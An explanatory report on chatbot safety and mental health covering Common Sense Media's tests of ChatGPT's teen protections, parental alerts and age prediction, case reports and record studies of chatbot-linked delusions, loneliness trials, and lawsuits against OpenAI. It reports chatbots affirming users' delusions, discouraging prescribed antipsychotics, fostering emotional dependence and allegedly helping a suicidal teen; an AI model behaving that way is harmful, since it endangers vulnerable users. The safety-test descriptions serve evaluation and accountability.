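Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teenage accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

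| What ChatGPT's answers to the 201 prompts included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If the testers ran each prompt once, the fall from 77% to 74% is about six answers and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 answers, which is less likely to be chance. A few subjects accounted for most of that fall. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its answers about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. The share fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use.

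The psychiatrists thought that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one. Unnecessary referrals may be harmful, because a teenager who gets a hotline number after asking about concentrating in class may ignore it in a later crisis.

The new version also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's answers to the most serious prompts included at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. This is a loss because a counsellor would usually want to know whether a teenager who mentions pills has already taken any.

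ChatGPT did much better in Common Sense Media's tests than in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's a year earlier. Common Sense Media found that it "did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm, eating disorders" or sexual roleplay. The group's clinicians often approved of what ChatGPT wrote, especially to users with eating disorders. The group still rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk," mainly because ChatGPT too often failed to connect a teenager in crisis with help.

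OpenAI did less well at keeping its promises about emotional dependence. ChatGPT reliably turned down romance, but its other answers to personal questions were mostly the same as before the launch, some of them nearly word for word. It still described things it enjoyed, and it told a tester who worried about talking to it too much that they didn't have to stop. In one conversation about psychosis, it agreed to erase from its memory what the user had disclosed. In another, a pop-up interrupted the user to have them pick which of two answers they preferred.

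The new settings may not be responsible for every difference in the results, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The group also did not measure how often its scorers agreed. It takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The group plainly did not go easy on OpenAI, although this funding would have been a reason to.

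This is some of the most useful evidence so far for the states suing over OpenAI's advertising, because it concerns ChatGPT's behavior in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was promoting its protections for teenagers.

### Parental alerts

Common Sense Media tested the alerts in two ways. In the first, its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert.

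The testers also used some accounts for weeks. Before the launch, they used one to send 541 prompts that the psychiatrists considered serious enough for a crisis resource. These led to two alerts, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after it. After the launch, they used a second account to send 251 such prompts, which also led to two alerts, both within an hour of the testers raising the subject. None of the alerts gave the time of the conversation, and none was repeated when the conversations continued.

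OpenAI may have detected many more of the 541 prompts and still sent only two alerts, because a parent who got hundreds would soon stop reading them. The three-day delay is harder to defend, given that Adam Raine made four suicide attempts in two weeks.

OpenAI says that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active, because accounts have to be linked for about three hours first. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but did not say how many. The group believes that alerts depend on a long history of worrying messages, but a three-hour wait would also explain why new accounts produced no alerts and older ones did. Repeating the test with accounts that had been linked for a week and contained no earlier mention of a crisis would show which explanation is right.

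OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the group's report. Until then, a mother who linked the accounts because she was worried about that evening could not have known that she would not get an alert.

Some delay is understandable, because a false alert can damage a family's trust or reveal to an abusive parent what a child has confided. But Common Sense Media says that in its tests, some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their users expect them to handle crises.

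### Age prediction

Many of these protections work only if OpenAI knows that the user is a teenager. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a plan to estimate whether users are under 18 and move them automatically to a more protected version. The system estimates age from how old the account is, when its owner uses it, what they talk about, and the age they give.

Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and behaved like younger teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning puberty, summer camp and schoolwork. OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its answers, which might convince a parent that the protections were on.

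The result shows that a user can state an age of 13 without triggering the change, but it does not give a general error rate, because seven days may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns of use. OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because it would otherwise treat some adults as children and ask them to prove their age to an outside company. But it could give the safer version to someone who plainly says they are 13 while it checks.

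### The new limits on violence

The rules that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 are too recent to judge fairly. ChatGPT is supposed to tell users of all ages less about earlier mass attacks and the attackers, including facts that anyone could look up elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reports that it will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. The restrictions apply whatever reason the user gives.

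These rules address a kind of conversation that appears in the Tumbler Ridge case, where Van Rootselaar wanted to know how people would remember her. A chatbot that refuses to compare killers by their victims offers less to someone who hopes to become a killer. Historians and journalists will also get worse answers, but they can use other sources.

ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question seems harmless, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). This sensibly avoids guessing each teenager's intentions, but it depends on age prediction. If OpenAI mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the stricter rule won't apply unless the teenager's recent chats contain warning signs.

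### Why tests and lawsuits can disagree

Common Sense Media found in its 2026 tests that ChatGPT did not directly help with suicide, but Adam Raine's chat log appears to show that it did. These findings can both be right, because Adam died in April 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced the model he used. Neither finding can therefore establish how the other model behaved.

The tests were also shorter than Adam's use of ChatGPT. RAND's researchers asked each question separately, and Common Sense Media's longest alert tests lasted an hour. Adam used ChatGPT regularly for seven months, by the end for several hours a day, and its memory feature kept details about him. Even a safeguard that worked in every short test could fail for a user like him.

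Like the plaintiffs' lawyers, testers select their material, writing prompts they expect to draw harmful answers. The finding that 53% of answers were harmful therefore doesn't show how often troubled teenagers get harmful answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the same warning about error rates in its own difficult tests.

When testers invent the users, scorers can judge whether an answer follows good clinical practice, but not how it would affect a real person. A tester playing a lonely teenager doesn't lose sleep, fall in love with the chatbot or feel relieved when it suggests talking to a parent. A clumsy hotline message might persuade a real user to call, and a kind, sensible reply might give an isolated user another reason to stay online.

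Researchers could narrow the gap by replaying real chat logs to current models, with permission from the users or their families. If ChatGPT now responded safely at the points where it failed Adam, that would be much better evidence of progress than a high score on invented prompts. The test would still be imperfect, because many of his messages were replies to what the old model had just written.

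## Studies of chatbot use and mental health

Studies of patients and ordinary users can sometimes show how people fare after talking to a chatbot, which tests with invented users cannot. So far, these studies give fairly good evidence that chatbots can reinforce delusions in people who are becoming ill, and tentative evidence that everyday use makes people slightly lonelier. No trial has been nearly large enough to show whether chatbots change the number of suicides or violent attacks.

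### Case reports of delusions

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis, but she had depression, anxiety and ADHD, took a prescription stimulant, and began using GPT-4o after losing 36 hours of sleep. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother. During another sleepless night, it also told her, "You're not crazy." She entered a psychiatric hospital a few hours later.

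Three months after that, she was off her antipsychotic medication, back on the stimulant and short of sleep again. The delusions returned, this time largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The relapse suggests she could become psychotic without the chatbot's help. ChatGPT may still have contributed to the first episode, because its replies in her chat log helped build the belief.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. GPT-4o told him, "You're not lost in delusion," and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused it in the emergency department and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken were more likely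 than the chatbot to have caused his illness. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment than that it can cause such an illness, because he gave his reason for refusing treatment at the time.

Three shorter reports also describe people whose illness had other possible causes: *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026), and *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026).

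| Patient | Earlier illness and other possible causes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 | Depression, anxiety and ADHD; a stimulant; lack of sleep | Pierre and colleagues |
| Man in his 30s | Heavy drug use; about five hours' sleep in six nights | Shah and Morrin |
| Man, 41 | Earlier psychosis caused by drugs, and another drug-induced episode alongside the chatbot use | Caldwell and Ho |
| Man, 19 | Social anxiety; psychosis that began before he spent most evenings with a chatbot | Palaniyappan and Krishnadas |
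| Girl, 13 | Fever, confusion and a week without sleep | Aquilina |

The case of a Danish man in his twenties is harder to explain this way. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became manic and decided that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this belief. He was under strain from his master's thesis and serious illness in his family, and bipolar disorder often begins at about his age, so he might have become ill anyway. But seven months after leaving hospital he had fully recovered, and he and his psychiatrists agree that ChatGPT contributed to his illness.

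Several of these cases involve lack of sleep, which can trigger mania. Mania also keeps people awake, which gives them more time to talk to a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, one of the 26-year-old's psychiatrists, says heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares it to the many showers one of his patients takes when manic, which are an early sign of the illness and not its cause. He also thinks a chatbot could worsen an episode or bring it on sooner.

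Clinicians disagree about how often they see delusions worsen with chatbot use. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI, some of them with no earlier mental illness (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*). John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of such patients that never came (Boles, 2026, *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*). If the problem is rare, one clinic could easily see several cases and another none.

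There is even less clinical evidence on violence. Becker's Behavioral Health also describes a forensic psychiatrist in California who evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in one year. She found that a chatbot had intensified delusions before the crime in two of them. Without a comparison group, she could not tell whether the chatbot made violence more likely.

### Searches of patient records

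Record searches cover all the patients in a health service, so they depend less on which cases doctors find striking enough to publish. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. Of more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, 181 notes about 126 patients contained at least one of these words.

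Aarhus University's *New research* found that chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of the patients. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt. They looked only for psychosis and found 73 relevant patients:

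- 28 whose psychosis the researchers linked to using a chatbot
- 17 who had used one with no apparent effect on their illness
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use

People with psychosis often build delusions around whatever technology is in the news, so a delusion about ChatGPT doesn't show that the patient ever talked to it.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the 28 linked cases came from 215,712 mental health patients, or about one in 7,700. The Danish figure for delusions is about one in 4,900. Both are minimum counts of suspected cases, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and many patients would not have mentioned them. The Danish man with the stock market delusion told emergency staff about ChatGPT, but nobody followed up. His psychiatrist read the chat log only months later, after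 he had contacted a journalist.

The Danish researchers looked for cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to a patient's illness. Some of those patients might have been just as ill without it, so these figures are not minimum counts of people whom chatbots made ill. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases the "tip of the iceberg." He warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions, so he has a theory to defend, though he accepts that the study does not prove causation.

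The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and become the subject of the delusion in 21%. They rarely found that it had set off new symptoms. This fits the case reports, although the researchers' rating system has not been clinically validated.

About 61% of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, argues that people in the early stages are looking for an explanation of strange new experiences, and a chatbot readily supplies one. Age may also contribute, since first episodes are most common in young adults, who use chatbots a lot.

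Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period also fell after the release, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Some of the difference may be because ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly and doctors were hearing more about the problem. The matching word was "ChatGPT" in only 54% of the cases, so some of the patients may have used other chatbots.

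### Surveys of young people

Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people with an AI companion also have human friends.

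The link to loneliness has at least three possible explanations. Chatbots may take up time that teenagers would have spent with friends, or teenagers with no plans may turn to chatbots. Something else, such as moving to a new school, could also cause both chatbot use and loneliness. Gallup asked about companionship and loneliness in the same survey, and the researchers acknowledge that its figures can't show which explanation is right.

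In the United States, 13% of people aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, use generative AI for mental health advice, according to RAND data in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. About 93% of the users RAND surveyed called the advice somewhat or very helpful. This is evidence that they liked the advice, but not that it was good, since a sycophantic chatbot would also get high ratings.

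Ages 18 to 21 are also among the peak years for the onset of psychosis. Many young people will therefore have confided in a chatbot shortly before a first episode, even if the chatbot did not contribute to it.

### Trials with ordinary users

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the best-known randomised trial of ChatGPT, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked, so lonely people couldn't sort themselves into one group.

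*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the outcomes the researchers chose in advance: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on ChatGPT. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

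People who used ChatGPT most were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. News reports often treat this as the main result, but people were not randomly assigned an amount of use, so the finding has the same weakness as Gallup's. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can compare ways of using the product but can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

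In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. About 84% of the participants used AI mainly for productivity.

The table compares the 14-day group with the one-day group. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another.

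| Outcome | Difference in the 14-day group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | 0.10 lower |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | 0.16 lower |
| Interactions in person | 0.18 higher |
| Social support | 0.10 higher |
| Emotional state | No significant difference |
| General psychological well-being | No significant difference |

A fall of 0.10 would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile, a change few people would notice. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for recipes and other help they would normally have got from AI. This suggests a cause that has little to do with sycophancy or romance. People have fewer reasons to talk to each other when a chatbot answers their small questions.

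There are reasons to be cautious about even this small effect. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those who gave up AI for 14 days earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the other group, and the money alone might have cheered some of them up. In the 14-day group, 14% dropped out, compared with 26% in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues also replaced their preregistered main analysis, though the other methods they tried gave similar estimates.

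The trial also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the people most attached to it, quite possibly including users as attached as Zane Shamblin. Participants who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who used ChatGPT for more hours a day did not benefit more.

Other experiments suggest a benefit. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. This need not contradict the result of taking AI away, because a chat may help someone for an evening even if months of chats leave them with fewer friends.

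None of these trials could have measured suicide. At the world rate, the expected number of suicides among 625 people over five weeks is about 0.005.

### Chatbots built for therapy

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had developed for treatment, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, significantly more than among people on the waiting list.

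These improvements are large, but it is easy to do better than a waiting list, because people on it know they are getting nothing while those in the treatment group expect to feel better. The trial excluded people with active suicidal intent, mania or psychosis, who are the users at issue in most of the lawsuits. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a message raised a safety concern.

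The result suggests that a chatbot can probably help some people with depression when clinicians design it and supervise its use. It provides little evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI built for general use and offered to hundreds of millions of people without such supervision. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "not impressed" by the therapy trials so far.

### Users who say a chatbot saved them

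*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Bethanie Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Without being asked, 30 of them (3%) said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Some of these students probably had nobody else to talk to in a crisis, and a reply of any kind may have helped them through it. But most suicidal crises pass without an attempt, so even the students can't know what they would have done without Replika. The survey also had no comparison group and could not include users who had died by suicide, so it would have missed any deaths to which Replika contributed.

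The lawsuits have the opposite bias. The accounts of thirty grateful users don't contradict a harmful chat log, because a chatbot could help some people and harm others. It could also have avoidable faults even if it saved more people than it harmed.

### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users died at that rate, and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, the total would be:

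1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 suicides a year

That is almost 300 a day. The estimate is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health, but a more exact rate would not change the point. If lawyers found 100 users who died by suicide in a year, those would be less than 0.1% of the deaths expected from coincidence alone.

Many of those who died would also have talked to ChatGPT about suicide. If just 5% did so in their last week, there would be 5,400 such chat logs a year, even if ChatGPT never made anyone worse.

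The same arithmetic applies to psychosis. In 2019, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 320,000 ChatGPT users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

The number of deaths among users therefore can't show whether ChatGPT causes harm, but the large total could also hide a real danger. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 1,080 more or fewer people would die each year. National statistics would be unlikely to reveal either change, because suicide rates also change for other reasons. The US rate rose by about 4% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

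Coincidence can explain why someone who died had been using ChatGPT, but not what ChatGPT wrote.

### What could settle the question

A trial would need about 260,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate within a year. To detect a 10% rise, it would need about 18 million in each. It would also be unethical to randomly assign people to use a chatbot that the researchers believed was dangerous.

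More practically, OpenAI could give each new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else some weeks later. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group went on to write messages with explicit suicidal intent. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users write such messages in a given week, which makes them far more common than suicides. About 1.1 million users in each group would be enough to detect a 10% difference in one week. The researchers would have to check whether users were safer or had merely stopped telling ChatGPT about their plans.

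The company may already have useful data of this kind. It could check whether users in the small trial of the sycophantic April 2025 update later showed more signs of delusion or suicidal intent than users who kept the old version.

Chatbots also give some people different answers, by chance, to nearly the same desperate message. With enough such cases, researchers could compare what happened after good and bad answers. They would need to match the earlier conversations closely, since those also affect the reply.

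OpenAI's records do not include deaths or hospital admissions. An independent body could match account details with health and death registers and remove the names before researchers saw the results. The matching would have to take place outside OpenAI, because users would have reason to object if the company received their medical records. Denmark would be a good place to start, because its national registers already link each resident's records through a personal identification number.

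A smaller study avoids some of these problems by asking patients for their chat logs. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to compare patients' chats with their treatment records. If a patient's messages became disordered before the chatbot began to agree with them, heavy use was probably a symptom at first. If the chatbot introduced a strange idea to someone who had been writing normally, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause. But the study includes only patients who volunteer, which excludes people who have died.

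Only OpenAI has the chats of users who died, those who recovered and the far larger number who were never in danger. It also knows which model version each of them used. Outside researchers can collect logs from volunteers and grieving families, but without the company's records they can't tell how many people got the same answers and came to no harm.

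## What the plaintiffs must prove and how courts have ruled

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that each part of a claim is more likely true than not. The evidence can concern a single person, so a court can hold OpenAI liable for one death without knowing whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

As of 8 December 2026, there is no known verdict against OpenAI over a suicide, a delusion or an attack. There is also no known ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone, or whether ChatGPT legally caused a death. Judges have mostly decided where cases should be heard and which documents the public may see.

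### The claims

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices, according to Edelson PC (2026). The firm's Tumbler Ridge suits add a claim of aiding and abetting. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists further claims in three of the October suits, including invasion of privacy, manslaughter, and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide.

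| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | ChatGPT is a product, and an unreasonably dangerous design caused the injury | Tests of the model version involved; training rules; safer designs that were available |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of a risk, and an adequate warning would have helped | Dated internal tests and incident reports; what users and parents had read |
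| Negligence | OpenAI owed the victim a duty of care and did not take reasonable precautions | Flags, reviewers' notes and staffing records |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knew of someone's wrongdoing and gave substantial help | Chat logs; proof of what employees knew |
| Wrongful death | One of these wrongs caused the death of a close relative | Chat logs, medical records and family testimony |

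Manslaughter and aiding a suicide are crimes, which families can't prosecute. But under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can count as negligence in a civil case. Four of the eight earliest coordinated cases rely on this rule, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Those plaintiffs would not have to argue about what a reasonable AI company does. However, California's law against aiding suicide covers only people who do it "deliberately." A language model's answer doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to help a user die, so negligence per se may be harder to prove than ordinary negligence.

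### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The rule doesn't apply to services, so OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the company wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), shows the difficulty. Two people sued the publisher of an encyclopedia after they relied on it to choose wild mushrooms and became gravely ill. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished books from pilots' navigation charts, which it compared to a compass.

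ChatGPT's explanation of a philosopher's views resembles a page in a book, but its memory feature and the setting that controls when a chat ends are more like parts of a machine. The families therefore focus on features, which Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, described to The San Francisco Focal as "deliberate design decisions." They must still connect a feature to the injury, but in the Raine case the alleged harm came largely through ChatGPT's words.

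If ChatGPT is a product, California has two tests for a design defect. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps the families considerably, because OpenAI holds most of the data on ChatGPT's risks and benefits.

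Whether ChatGPT counts as a product also affects what evidence a jury may hear. California normally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making one. Its supreme court decided in 1974 that this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability. If their product claims survive, the families could therefore make more use of the 52% fall in undesired answers about suicide that OpenAI reported. They would still have to show that OpenAI could have built the safer version in time.

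One terrible answer doesn't settle whether ChatGPT's design was defective. Repeated tests of the version Adam Raine used would be better evidence, but the court may have to order OpenAI to provide the retired model.

### Failure to warn

In California, plaintiffs bringing a strict liability claim over a missing warning must show that the manufacturer knew of the risk or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge available at the time. OpenAI's August 2024 warning about emotional reliance helps plaintiffs show this in the suicide cases, but it is much less useful for showing that the company knew a user might kill his mother.

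Judge Richard Seeborg made a similar distinction in the case brought by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate. He wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal.

The plaintiffs must also show that a warning could have changed what happened. Adam's parents could say that they would have checked his phone or stopped him from using ChatGPT. Almost any grieving parent would sincerely say the same, so jurors would have to decide whether to believe them. The people shot in Tumbler Ridge weren't using ChatGPT, so a notice on its screen could not have protected them unless it changed what Jesse Van Rootselaar or her family did. Their complaint about a warning is really that OpenAI didn't warn the police, and that claim depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to protect strangers.

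### The duty to protect strangers

US law usually doesn't require anyone to control a stranger or report a threat. A man who overhears his neighbour threaten someone may have a moral duty to call the police, but the victim generally can't sue him for staying silent. The main exceptions involve a special relationship, such as that between a jailer and a prisoner.

The California Supreme Court created an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

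The court ruled that when therapists determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of their profession, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim or telling the police.

One can reasonably argue that this duty should extend to OpenAI, which invites people to confide in ChatGPT, scans what they write, and employs specialists to assess threats. By June 2025 its staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages and taken them seriously enough to ban her. They knew much more than a bystander who overhears one remark, and the company could have reported her with very little effort.

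But unlike therapists, OpenAI's reviewers can't interview her, and they deal with an enormous number of accounts. If the law made OpenAI liable for every threat its staff should have recognised, the company would have a strong incentive to report far too many people. It might also read fewer chats to avoid learning of threats. A court could reduce both problems by limiting the duty to cases that trained staff have already reviewed and judged credible.

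Later limits on *Tarasoff* are a more immediate obstacle for the plaintiffs. In 1980 the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a teenager after he threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed one within a day. A California statute now limits a therapist's liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. OpenAI says that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned her old school or any plaintiff. If so, even a therapist in OpenAI's position might not have been liable.

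A better argument for the plaintiffs is that OpenAI was more than a bystander, because its product allegedly encouraged and helped the attacker. California generally expects people to take reasonable care that their own conduct doesn't endanger others. In 1975 its supreme court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led two teenagers to race after a disc jockey and force another motorist off the road, killing him. The station was liable because its contest had created the risk. On this view, the plaintiffs don't need to rely on *Tarasoff* if they can prove that ChatGPT made an attack more likely.

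The same argument matters in the suicide cases, because another California precedent favours OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The court ruled that counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT had no such duty either, and ChatGPT did refer Adam to other help. His parents can answer that the pastors were accused of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from confiding in his mother and answered his questions about methods.

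OpenAI has a stronger argument that it had no duty to warn in the Florida State University case than in the Tumbler Ridge case, unless evidence emerges that its staff read the Florida gunman's chats before the attack.

### Two new California laws

Two statutes that took effect on 1 January 2026 may help some plaintiffs. One, SB 243, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring at-risk users to crisis services. It also lets injured people sue. OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT, a general assistant, fits the definition, which depends partly on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs.

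The California law took effect after Adam Raine's death but before Mathias Habib's alleged conversations about suicide in March and April 2026. Habib's family would also have to show that the law protects a user in Lebanon.

The other statute, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute causation and argue that other people were at fault.

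### Aiding and abetting

To win their aiding and abetting claim, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs generally have to show that OpenAI actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help or encouragement. Carelessness is not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services. The Court was interpreting a federal terrorism law, so its decision doesn't control this claim, but OpenAI can cite the Court's reasoning about companies that offer their services to the general public.

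ChatGPT's alleged role is more active than a search engine's. Jay Edelson, who represents many of the plaintiffs, contrasted it with a Google search for somewhere to buy a gun: "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders." He was speaking about the September suits, which accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

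The plaintiffs may have difficulty showing that OpenAI's knowledge and ChatGPT's help coincided. Staff reviewed the first account, but some of the most serious alleged help came later, on the second. Silence about the first account would not normally count as assistance. The plaintiffs need either messages from before the ban in which ChatGPT gave substantial help, along with proof that the reviewers read them, or evidence that someone at OpenAI knew about the second account.

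### How the law treats causation

Plaintiffs have to prove two kinds of causation. Actual cause depends on whether the person would have been hurt anyway. In California, the conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Proximate cause limits responsibility, usually to harm that was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did wrong.

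Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a later choice that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and a death. They often treated a crime by someone else the same way. Both rules have exceptions. A criminal act doesn't break the link if it is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar attacks a tenant. Hospitals can be liable for a patient's suicide because preventing it is part of their job.

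For other defendants, the California appellate decision *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) distinguishes negligence from intentional harm. If the defendant was negligent, the family has to show that the injury produced an uncontrollable impulse to die. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the family only has to show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. This may help explain why the Raines changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

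### Causation in the Raine case

OpenAI's best evidence on causation is Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts. That history makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but it isn't a complete defence. A defendant who makes an existing illness worse can be liable for the additional harm.

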